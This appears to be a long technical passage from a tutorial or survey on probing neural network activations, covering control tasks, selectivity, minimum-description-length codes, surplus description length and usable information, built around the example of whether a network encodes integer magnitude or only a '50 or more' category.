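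Now suppose the test uses 20 integers that were missing from the training data. As described earlier, accuracy on coin-flip labels then falls to 50%, while a probe for "50 or more" on a straight code still succeeds, so its selectivity rises to about 50 points. The same is true of "43 or more", "17 or more" and any other single threshold that leaves enough training examples on each side of it. Selectivity is now just accuracy minus a constant, so it cannot show that the network treats 50 as special. (Moving the boundary and training the probe again is a separate test.)

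The random labels should also occur at the same frequencies as the real ones. There are 25 primes below 100, so a probe that always answers "not prime" is right 75% of the time. If the control labels were coin flips, always giving one answer would be right only about 50% of the time, so the probe would appear to have a selectivity of 25 points without having learned anything. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing their random tags at the real tags' frequencies.

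A single random labelling also gives a poor estimate of the control score. If a probe gives every sentence about an integer the same label, its score on 20 unseen integers has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, however many sentences there are about each integer. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares a control that randomises the labels with one that randomises the probe's direction. It finds that their scores differ more in spread than in average, so it measures results relative to each control's spread.

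*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for how they count characters in words, argues that control tasks don't apply when the training and test words are entirely different. A memorised label for one word would indeed be useless on another. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports such a control for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It gave every question one fixed random answer from A to D and trained linear probes with five-fold cross-validation, which tests each question on a probe trained on the others. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the model's processing and below 10 at another. If no question appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could not have used a memorised answer, and the selectivity figures mostly reflect how far accuracy on the real answers exceeded chance.

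### Controls for a continuous target

For a regression, the experimenter has to randomise a quantity. They can randomise integers in several ways, each of which preserves a different part of the real target's structure.

The simplest is to shuffle the magnitudes across all the sentences, so that two sentences about 37 usually get different targets. Another is to permute the magnitudes among the integers, so that every sentence about 37 might have the target 71. This is closest to Hewitt and Liang's design. A third is to use a random smooth function of magnitude, for example a wave

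f(θ) = sin(2πθ/100 + φ)

with a random starting point φ. Under this target, 72 and 73 have similar values, as they do in the real task, but the values no longer rise steadily from 0 to 99. The experimenter can also shuffle magnitudes only among sentences in the same category, so that a sentence about 73 may get the target 58 but never 20.

The table gives the R² that a linear probe would reach on each target, averaged over many random draws. The values are for activations without noise, plenty of training data, and test sentences about the same integers as the training sentences. The straight code contains only magnitude, and the category code contains only "50 or more".

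| Target | What the control preserves | R², straight code | R², category code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real magnitudes | – | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled across sentences | The distribution of values | 0 | 0 |
| Permuted among integers | The distribution, and one value per integer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One random wave | One value per integer, and similar values for neighbours | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled within each category | The distribution, and the category | 0.56 | 0.75 |

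Magnitude looks selective against the first two controls, with a selectivity of about 0.75, even if h contains only the category. The regression team would correctly conclude that its result was not due to memorisation, but it could not conclude that the network represents magnitude.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses shuffled targets for physical quantities such as angles. Its control probe takes the true state of the environment as input rather than a model's activations, so the same control score applies to every model. The paper reports each model's average error as a percentage of the control's error. On the integers, always guessing the mean gives an average error of 25. A probe that has only the category is off by 12.5 on average and would score 50%, while the probe that misses every integer by 5 would score 20%. This scale shows the loss of detail, but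 a value below 100% still means only that h contains some information about magnitude.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probes language models throughout training for grammatical labels and for statistics of short word sequences. On the sequence statistics, the control probe could not predict words it had not seen, and selectivity, measured with R², came out higher than the real probe's own score. This is possible because R² can be negative. If a control probe's guesses for unseen integers vary as much as the true targets but are unrelated to them, the squared error is about twice the variance and R² is about −1. A real R² of 0.97 then gives a selectivity of 1.97. Setting negative control scores to zero would avoid this.

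For many of the other tasks in that paper, the control score hardly changed during training, so the selectivity curve had almost the same shape as the real accuracy curve but was lower. Selectivity was negative for two measures of sentence structure, the depth of a word in the grammatical tree and the distance to the word it depends on. The paper's explanation is that the probe could recognise words easily, which helped it on the control task, while the real targets depended more on context. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value did not mean that the models had learned nothing about these properties.

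Random smooth functions can also produce negative selectivity, for a different reason. On the circular code described earlier, a linear regression for magnitude has an R² of about 0.61. A linear probe can exactly reproduce any wave that completes one cycle around the circle, because sin(2πθ/100 + φ) is a weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates, so the control R² is 1 and selectivity is −0.39. On a straight code, selectivity would be 0.70. This control tests whether magnitude is easier to decode than other smooth functions of magnitude, which depends on the shape of the code. The result also depends on which functions the experimenter chooses. With waves that complete two cycles over the range, the control R² on a straight code drops from 0.30 to about 0.08.

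### Controls that keep part of the structure

Several studies from 2026 use controls that target a specific shortcut available to the probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a language model was trained on test questions by probing for differences between two sets of questions. The sets may also differ in style or topic, so the paper requires two controls, a task with random labels and the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. A surface control would also be useful for the integers. "50 or more" depends only on the first digit of a two-digit number, so a probe might be decoding the written digit rather than a representation of size.

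*Refit the Probe* (2026) trains networks on sequences in which the correct label can change at every step, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For its control probes, the paper gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. This preserves how common each label is at each position, which shuffling individual labels would not. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored about 24%, which a probe could get from position alone, while the probes trained on the correct labels scored 100%.

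*From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) shuffles labels in a way that preserves less. It probes an image generator's intermediate states for ten image classes, and permutes the labels separately in the training, validation and test sets, so memorising the training labels can't help a probe on the test set. Control scores stayed at the level expected for unrelated labels. Accuracy on the real labels was 40 percentage points higher on average, and the difference ranged from 8 to 88 points across conditions.

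*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) probes language models for support for political parties, and includes a shuffled control and a comparison of classification with regression. A classifier did better than probes with shuffled labels or random weights, which were near chance. It also did better than regressions on yes-or-no labels and on continuous levels of support. The shuffled control makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The comparison with regression is more relevant to the two teams' dispute, but the paper scores all the probes with F1, which rewards correct labels and therefore favours a probe trained as a classifier.

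Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used two controls to separate a label from a graded quantity that partly predicts it. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 tasks step by step, and saved the activation h at each token of the reasoning. They then copied each h into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled h "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from h.

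States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by decoding a state's position and predicting the success rate for that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built one control to measure how well a probe can memorise labels for positions, and another to measure how much the real success rates help.

- The origin control gives each position one random label, which all states at that position share. It preserves the overall success rate for the task and layer.
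- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. It preserves the success rate at each position, but it is now random which questions succeed there.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the 25 tasks for the layer they used in their main analysis.

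| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control is above chance because chains of reasoning share token positions, so the probe can memorise a label for each position in training and use it in the test. The within-position control is only slightly above chance, so the real success rates by position explain little of the probes' performance. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes, though on a causal judgement task Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, with a selectivity of 0.042. This is good evidence that the activations differ between recovering and failed states at the same position, but it doesn't show which other differences between questions the probe uses.

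The within-position control works because the label can vary while position stays the same. The corresponding control for the integers would shuffle the "50 or more" labels among sentences about the same integer. But all sentences about 73 have the same label, so the control task would be identical to the real one, and selectivity would be zero for every probe and every network. No control of this kind can show that h contains information about the category beyond its information about magnitude, because magnitude determines the category.

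A control task can shuffle the magnitudes within each category, as in the last row of the earlier table. If h contains only the category, R² is 0.75 on both the real and the shuffled magnitudes, and selectivity is zero. The regression team's probe has an R² of 0.97 on the real magnitudes. No probe can exceed 0.75 on the shuffled ones, so the selectivity would be at least 0.22, and about 0.41 if the code is straight. The team could therefore rule out a network that represents only "50 or more", but not one with six size classes, or one that stores both the category and the magnitude in h and uses only the category in later layers.

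Belinkov describes a different kind of control, which he developed with Ravichander and Hovy in 2021. They build datasets on which a property cannot help with the network's original task, then probe for the property anyway. For the integers, we could train a network only on questions whose answers never depend on whether a number is at least 50. If the questions still required magnitude, a probe would probably decode "50 or more" from this network too, so its success would not show that the network needed the category.

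## Minimum-description-length probing

Selectivity can change with the penalty on a probe's coefficients, even when the activations stay the same. Minimum-description-length probing includes the probe's complexity in its score, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises the labels needs more bits than one that finds a simple rule. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

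The resulting score, the codelength, is good at detecting memorisation. It is less useful to the two teams if the label is "50 or more", because that label takes few bits to send whether the activations contain the magnitude or only the category. The magnitude takes few bits to send only if the activations contain it, so the codelength for the magnitude is more informative.

### Sending labels with a probe

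Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. If they share a probe that assigns a probability to every possible label, Alice can send all the labels in

L = −Σ log₂ p(cᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, plus at most one for the whole message. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit. At 0.99 it costs 0.014 bits, and at 0.01 it costs 6.6. The sum is the probe's cross-entropy, so training a probe to predict labels is the same task as compressing them. For comparison, a uniform code ignores the activations and spends log₂ K bits on each label, where K is the number of classes.

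But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so she has to send it or give him a way to rebuild it. Voita and Titov use two codes, and the bits this takes are counted differently in each.

The variational code charges for the probe's coefficients, written w. In its simplest form, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the m coefficients and on a precision ε for each of them. Alice sends w and then the labels, for a total of

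−log₂(α(w) εᵐ) − Σ log₂ p_w(cᵢ | hᵢ)

Sending every coefficient to the same precision wastes bits, since many of them could change a little without affecting the predictions. The variational code therefore replaces the exact values with a distribution β over coefficients:

L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_w(cᵢ | hᵢ)]

E is the average over coefficients drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β departs from the prior, and it grows as β becomes more precise. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which also describes codelength probes, traces this formula to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993.

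For example, the probe for "50 or more" could be a single threshold with a uniform prior from 0 to 100. Any threshold between 49 and 50 labels every integer correctly, so Alice can make β uniform over that interval. The divergence of β from the prior is log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, and sending the labels then takes no additional bits. A threshold stated to three decimals would take 16.6 bits and label the integers no more accurately.

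The online code never sends any coefficients. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random starting point and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, up to n. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

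L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(labels in block j+1 | activations in block j+1)

where pⱼ is the probe trained on the first j blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code, because it predicts most of the later labels well.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences about random integers from 0 to 99, split into blocks that end at sentences 10, 100 and 1,000. Each label records whether the integer is 50 or more. The first 10 labels take 1 bit each. If the probe trained on those 10 encodes each of the next 90 labels in 0.3 bits, and the probe trained on the first 100 encodes each of the last 900 in 0.05 bits, the codelength is 10 + 27 + 45 = 82 bits. The uniform code takes 1,000 bits.

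Now give each integer a coin-flip label, and suppose the probe memorises perfectly. It is certain about integers it has seen and gives the others a probability of 0.5. After 10 sentences it has still to meet about 90% of the integers, and after 100 sentences about 37%. The codelength is roughly 10 + 81 + 329 = 420 bits. Both probes may end up with perfect accuracy, but the random labels take five times as many bits. (The coarse blocks account for much of the 420. If Alice and Bob retrained after every label, the cost would be about 100 bits, one for each integer.)

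Voita and Titov also split the length of the online code into two parts. The final probe's total cross-entropy on all the labels is the number of bits needed to describe the data, and they interpret the remaining bits as describing the model. If the final probe for "50 or more" has a total cross-entropy of 20 bits on the 1,000 labels, the other 62 of the 82 bits describe the model.

### Codelength on ELMo

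Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random control tags, using the same language model, ELMo. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors, before the model uses context. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then the random tags, and codelengths are in thousands of bits.

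| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The uniform code would need about 5,100 kbits for the roughly 950,000 training words, so all of these codes are much shorter. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but both codes needed more bits for the random tags because the probe had to memorise a tag for each word. Judged by accuracy alone, the word vectors would seem to encode the random tags better.

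The control codes were roughly five to six times as long as the real ones on layers 1 and 2, but on layer 0 they were only 1.6 times as long with the variational code and 1.7 times with the online code. The control task could still be distinguished by codelength on layer 0, but the difference was smaller than the factor of at least two that Voita and Titov describe.

The variational code showed that the extra bits went into describing a larger probe. Its prior favors removing unnecessary units. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags.

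Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags under both methods, but layer 2 has higher selectivity, at 7.9 points against layer 1's 5.6, as it did with Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. Random tags are harder to learn from layer 2, which raises its selectivity even though the real tags also take more bits. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength would also rank layer 2 higher. The real codelength is a more direct measure of how easily a probe can learn the real tags.

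Voita and Titov also repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, varying the number of hidden layers and units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but their code was longer in all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 could also depend on the random seed. The layers scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Their codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

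The rankings and the codelengths for the real tags are more stable than codelengths in general. On layer 1, the online code for the real tags ranged from 87 to 96 kbits across the ten settings. For the random tags it ranged from 477 to 790 kbits, and the smallest probes produced the longest codes because they could not memorise as well. The ratio of the two codes could therefore be about 5 or about 9, depending on the probe.

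Another test compared trained ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. For parts of speech, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kbits. Codes were generally longer for the random model on all seven tasks. An exception was layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There the variational code was shorter for the random model, at 54.3 kbits against 56.8, but the online code was shorter for the trained model, at 55 against 65. The two codes usually agree, but a small difference in one of them is weak evidence.

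### Ten bits against one

To apply the method to the two teams, let the magnitude be any number between 0 and 100, including decimals, so that 1,000 sentences contain 1,000 different magnitudes. Suppose that h gives the magnitude exactly along one known line. Bob can put the sentences in order, but he does not know where the boundary between "no" and "yes" falls. It can be before the first sentence, after the last one or in any of the 999 gaps between them, which makes 1,001 places. Alice needs only to tell him which place it is, at a cost of

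log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits

This determines all 1,000 labels. The online code has the same total length if Bob starts with equal probabilities for the 1,001 places and updates them after each label. The probabilities he gives to the successive labels multiply to the probability he gave the whole sequence at the start, which is 1/1,001.

Now suppose h contains only the category. Then h takes one of two values, and Alice needs 1 bit to tell Bob which one means "yes". The code lengths under the two hypotheses therefore differ by about 9 bits over the whole dataset.

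No ordinary probe is precise enough to detect this gap. A probe that gets every label right but is never more than 99% confident needs at least 14.5 bits to encode 1,000 labels, and a single mistake at that confidence adds 6.6 bits. A real probe also has to learn the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which takes many more bits under either hypothesis. More data does not help much, because the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. With 950,000 different magnitudes, the gap would still be about 19 bits, whereas the codelengths for ELMo's real tags on layer 1 varied by about 9,000 bits between probe settings.

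Noise can even make the category code look worse than the magnitude code as a source for the category. Suppose h gives the magnitude with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5. Most labels remain certain, but those near the boundary do not, and sending all 1,000 takes a little over 130 bits. If an earlier layer had turned the same noisy magnitude into a hard category, about 4% of the labels would be wrong. Bob could not tell which ones, so sending all 1,000 would take about 240 bits.

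The comparison is much clearer if the target is the magnitude. To one decimal place, there are 1,000 possible values between 0 and 100, and a uniform code uses log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for each. If h contains the exact magnitude, each value takes almost no bits once Bob has learned to read it from h. If h contains only the category, 500 values remain possible, so each sentence takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, which adds up to almost 9,000 bits over 1,000 sentences.

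The table compares four kinds of activation under the best possible probe. It leaves out the cost of finding the relevant direction in h.

| What h contains | 1,000 labels for "50 or more" (bits in total) | Magnitude to one decimal (bits per sentence) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact magnitude | 10 | Almost 0 |
| Magnitude with a typical error of 5 | Just over 130 | 7.7 |
| Six equal size classes | 6 or fewer | 7.4 |
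| Only "50 or more" | 1 | 9.0 |

The regression team's R² of 0.97 corresponds to a typical error of 5. A code that uses a magnitude this noisy saves 1.3 bits per sentence compared with the category alone, or about 1,300 bits over 1,000 sentences, which is easily enough to measure. But a code that uses six size classes is slightly shorter, so codelength, like R², cannot rule out the six classes.

The argument also requires that the category code carry no trace of the magnitude within each category, because a probe may be able to use even a faint trace to transmit the magnitude in few bits.

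### Comparing two targets

The codelengths of the category and the magnitude are not directly comparable, because the magnitude has more possible values. In the noisy code above, encoding "50 or more" takes about 0.13 bits per sentence, and encoding the magnitude takes 7.7. Dividing by the length of the uniform code does not make them comparable. The category's code is 7.7 times shorter than its uniform code, while the magnitude's is only 1.3 times shorter. A researcher might conclude that the network mainly represents the category, even though h contains only a noisy magnitude.

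Subtracting instead of dividing reverses the ranking. The activations save 0.87 bits per sentence on the category and 2.3 bits on the magnitude. Neither calculation lets us distinguish between the hypotheses, since we would expect both results from the same code. The useful comparison is how many bits the activations save on a fixed target beyond what the category alone would save.

A continuous target also needs a stated precision, because a probability density at an exact value is not a probability, and its negative logarithm is not the length of any message. If a regression probe predicts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, its density at the centre is about 4, and the supposed codelength there would be about −2 bits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) makes the same point about the coefficients in a two-part code.

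Once the experimenter chooses a precision, they can count the possible values and compute a real codelength. Going from one decimal place to two adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the codelength of the magnitude. The noisy code then uses 11.0 bits per sentence and the category code 12.3. The difference is still 1.3 bits, so it is better to report than the ratio, which moves towards 1 as the precision increases. The difference does change if the precision is much coarser than the noise. At the extreme, with only two possible values, the magnitude target becomes the category.

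### Codelength depends on the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that codelength can rank representations differently as the dataset grows. They describe probing scores using a curve of a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. Validation loss is one point on this curve. The online codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset, so it depends on that size.

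They found such a reversal on the same part-of-speech task and the same ELMo layers. With 461 training examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, about 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 0 had the longest code, 76% longer than layer 1's.

Whitney and colleagues also constructed a case in which the reversal has a clear cause. The label is whether a particular subset of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the original string of d bits. A probe can predict the label from the noisy copy immediately, but never perfectly. The original string is useless until the probe has seen enough examples to work out which bits matter, usually a little more than d. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter codelength on small datasets, and the original string gives the shorter one on large datasets.

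Their alternative is surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a chosen tolerance ε:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, and the sum has infinitely many terms. The surplus measures the bits needed to learn a good enough probe, rather than the bits needed to send one dataset. In the earlier example, the loss was 1 bit for the first 10 labels, 0.3 for the next 90 and 0.05 after that. With ε = 0.1, the surplus is 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.2 = 27 bits. If the dataset grew to 10,000 labels and the loss stayed at 0.05, the online code would grow from 82 to 532 bits, but the surplus would still be 27.

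With too little data, the surplus can only be bounded from below. With 461 examples, Whitney and colleagues had only lower bounds for every ELMo layer. With 474,838 examples, they obtained values for layers 1 and 2, with a smaller surplus for layer 1, but still had only a lower bound for layer 0.

Surplus description length suits the two teams because they can choose a tolerance that a probe with only the category cannot meet. For magnitudes given to one decimal place, they could set ε at 8 bits. A probe that has only "50 or more" never gets below 9 bits, so its surplus grows without limit. A probe on the noisy magnitude can reach 7.7 bits, so its surplus is finite. The teams would check whether the loss on new sentences falls below 8 bits. If it did not, they could not tell from this alone whether h contained only the category or they needed more data.

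Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why a learner may switch from one feature to another as it gets more data. Each candidate predictor has a fixed cost for the model and a further cost for every example:

total cost = cost of the model + N × (cost per example)

A simple predictor gives the shorter total description when there are few examples, but as N grows, a more accurate predictor eventually saves enough bits to offset its longer fixed part. Suppose h contains a prominent category label and a fainter, noisy magnitude. A magnitude probe that reads only the label needs 1 bit plus 9.0 bits per sentence. If a probe that learns to read the magnitude needs 500 bits plus 7.7 bits per sentence, its total becomes shorter after about 390 sentences. A team with 200 sentences might therefore wrongly conclude that the network encodes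 only the category.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The images also contained a colour correlated with the answer and, in some experiments, small watermark patterns that helped predict it. With more data, the networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape, or from shape to the more complicated watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the theory predicts a sudden switch and the networks shifted gradually. These networks were image classifiers rather than probes, but training a probe involves the same choice between features of h.

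### The learner is part of the measure

Researchers who measure codelength choose a prior or a training procedure instead of a probe. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) treats different methods of compressing a network as different measures of description length. A code that cannot efficiently describe some pattern in the coefficients will penalise probes that rely on that pattern.

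For example, take the earlier code that contained 10c and θ/1000, where a probe needs a coefficient of 1,000 on the second number to read the magnitude. Suppose the prior for each coefficient is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty for a coefficient of 1,000 is then about 720,000 bits, far more than the 9,000 bits it could save on 1,000 sentences. The best variational code would ignore the residue and rely on the category. If the experimenter multiplied the second number by 1,000 before training, the penalty would be less than a bit, though h would carry exactly the same information. (Some priors, including many that encourage sparse probes, are less sensitive to scale.)

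The online code depends on the learner in a similar way. Gradient descent may take many steps to find a faint feature, and each label it predicts badly in the meantime adds to the code length. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the probing algorithm, including its architecture. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can contain any amount of prior knowledge about a task. If Bob's probe started with a threshold fixed at 50, learning the category from the magnitude would take almost no bits, and even the 9-bit gap would disappear.

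Two papers from 2026 examine what the online codelength says about the model that it trains. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on new data:

EDL = L(online) − n × (test loss of the final model)

This is close to surplus description length, but it uses the loss the model achieved instead of a chosen tolerance or the best possible loss. They interpret it as the amount of useful structure the model has learned from the training labels. The measure depends on the training algorithm, and it can be negative if training makes predictions on new data worse.

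Donoway and colleagues prove that the average excess description length is zero when every label is independent and random, because nothing learned from one label helps to predict another. Hewitt and Liang's random labels don't meet this condition, because every occurrence of a word has the same label. On the coin-flip labels for 100 integers, a perfect memoriser that retrains after every label uses about 100 bits and then labels new sentences about those integers without error, so its excess description length is about 100 bits. The measure therefore counts memorised labels as learning if they remain useful on the test set.

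They also point out that a label can give more information about the rule than the number of bits needed to encode it. If a model assigns equal probability to yes and no, encoding the label takes 1 bit, but the label may rule out all but one of m possible rules, which removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. A short code can therefore mean that the learner began with only a few candidate rules, rather than that the activations made the rule obvious.

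Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study the regret, which is the difference between the online codelength and the final model's cross-entropy on its own training labels. Voita and Titov interpreted this difference as the part of the codelength that describes the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that, for a two-part code, the regret is an upper bound on the model's description length, because the message includes the model and its encoding of the data cannot be shorter than the one given by the best model in hindsight.

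The online code has no separate part for the model, so Yang and colleagues needed a different argument. Under certain conditions, they prove that the average regret is at least

I(w; labels | inputs) + KL(true label distribution ‖ online predictions)

The first term is the information that the trained coefficients contain about the labels, given the inputs. For deterministic training, it is also the average description length of the coefficients under a code suited to the training algorithm. The theorem requires the final model to assign the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could assign them by working backwards from the inputs and the coefficients. This condition fails when the model fits the labels badly, or when it memorises them so strongly that the coefficients almost uniquely identify them.

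The theorem only partly supports Voita and Titov's interpretation. If the inputs determine the labels, as they do for "50 or more", the first term is zero, and the theorem gives no information about the probe's complexity. With random control labels, the term can be large, but a successful probe has to memorise them, and memorisation is one case in which the condition can fail.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100 and measured the regret of each. Regret had a correlation of about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10, and a similarly strong one on CIFAR-100. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length. These results suggest that regret tracks how much a trained model has memorised. In probing, that model is the probe, and its complexity does not show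 whether the probed network uses the magnitude or the category.

### Frequency bands in a time-series model

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, used codelength on categories derived from a continuous parameter. They studied the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts time series. Its inputs were pure sine waves from 2 to 250 Hz, sampled 512 times a second. They split this frequency range into a lower and an upper band, then split the bands again, which gave seven yes-or-no tasks with different boundaries.

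They trained linear probes with an online code after each of the model's four decoder blocks and after its output layer. They scored each probe by its space saving, 1 − L/L(uniform), which is 0 for a code no better than guessing and approaches 1 for a very short code. The saving was close to 1 after every block and lower at the output layer, especially for the low-frequency tasks. Accuracy was nearly 100% in the blocks and ranged from 86% to 99.5% at the output layer.

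With random labels, the space saving was zero or negative, which Pagani and colleagues take as confirmation that the probes were selective. This check is weak if each input had its own random label. In online coding, the probe predicts each label before training on it, so even a probe with unlimited memory could not compress independent labels. Giving all waves of the same frequency the same random label, following Hewitt and Liang's design, would have tested memorisation.

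Accuracy at individual frequencies was more informative about the form of the code, because it showed differences that a single codelength for each task would have hidden. In six of the seven tasks, accuracy dropped near the boundary, as it would if the model encoded a slightly imprecise frequency or a category computed from one. There were also isolated failures, such as those at 32 and 160 Hz. The model divides its input into patches of 16 samples, and at multiples of 32 Hz a whole number of cycles fits into each patch, so successive patches are identical. Pagani and colleagues consider this the main cause, although there were no failures at some multiples of 32 Hz and there was one at 112 Hz, which is not a multiple.

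They report codelengths for the bands, not for frequency itself. Encoding frequency at a stated precision would have better tested whether the activations contained more than band membership.

Pagani and colleagues also removed the low-or-high label from the activations with LEACE, a method that changes them as little as possible while making the label impossible for a linear probe to decode. They then had the model continue each wave and measured the error in the dominant frequency of its output. The typical error rose from 137.7 Hz to at most 140.8 Hz, a statistically significant increase of about 2%. Removing the label only at the output layer reduced the error to 134.3 Hz. They conclude that removing the label is enough to impair the model's output.

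The small increase is hard to interpret because the model was already doing badly. It reproduced frequencies reliably only up to about 25 Hz, and its output broke down above 130 Hz. The researchers estimated that losing all frequency information would give an error of about 145 Hz, so the error had little room to grow.

Removing the label may also have removed the frequency. If h encodes frequency along a straight line, the direction that correlates with "low or high" also encodes the frequency. After LEACE, a linear probe could then decode neither, and any damage to the output could come from losing either one.

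## Tests that treat the parameter and the category as rivals

When researchers test each label separately, a straight code for magnitude scores well on both magnitude and "50 or more", whether they measure accuracy, selectivity or codelength. To compare the two variables directly, they can give a probe one variable and measure what the activations add about the other, or check whether the activations change differently at 50 than elsewhere on the number line.

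### What the activations add to a known variable

Suppose a probe receives the true magnitude together with h. The magnitude already determines the category, so h has nothing to add:

I(c; h | θ) = H(c | θ) − H(c | θ, h) = 0 − 0 = 0

If the probe receives the true category instead, h can add as much as 5.64 bits of information about the magnitude. The table gives the amounts in bits for four kinds of activation.

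| What h contains | About magnitude | About "50 or more" | Magnitude, once the category is known | Category, once the magnitude is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact magnitude | 6.64 | 1 | 5.64 | 0 |
| Ten equal size classes | 3.32 | 1 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Only "50 or more" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact magnitude and a separate label for "50 or more" | 6.64 | 1 | 5.64 | 0 |

If a probe can decode any differences within a category, the network does not represent only "50 or more". But the first and last rows are identical, so an unrestricted probe cannot show whether h has a separate category label as well as the magnitude.

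A restricted probe sometimes can. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information for predictors with limited abilities. They call it V-information, where V is the family of predictors allowed, and it is also known as usable information. For a target T,

I_V(h → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | h)

H_V(T | h) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach on T when it receives h, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any can reach without h. V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

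R² is another special case. If V consists of linear regressions that predict a normal distribution with a variance of ½, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target. The regression that misses every integer by 5 then extracts 833.25 − 25 = 808.25 units, and a regression given only the category extracts 625. Measuring magnitude in tens would make these figures a hundred times smaller, so they can't be compared with the 1 bit that a classifier extracts about "50 or more".

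Computation can create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message does this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a very nonlinear code can hold much information about a property but little that is usable. So a network that already has the magnitude can still do useful work by computing a label from it.

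Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this idea to measure what a representation adds to a baseline B. They train one probe on B and h joined together, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. If the score is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates

I_V(h → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, h)

Researchers had more often trained one probe on h and another on B and compared the scores. This can be misleading if h and B contain different parts of the answer. Suppose B is a word's identity, and h encodes the word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as with "run". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on h alone would do worse than one on B, even though h contains exactly the information that B lacks.

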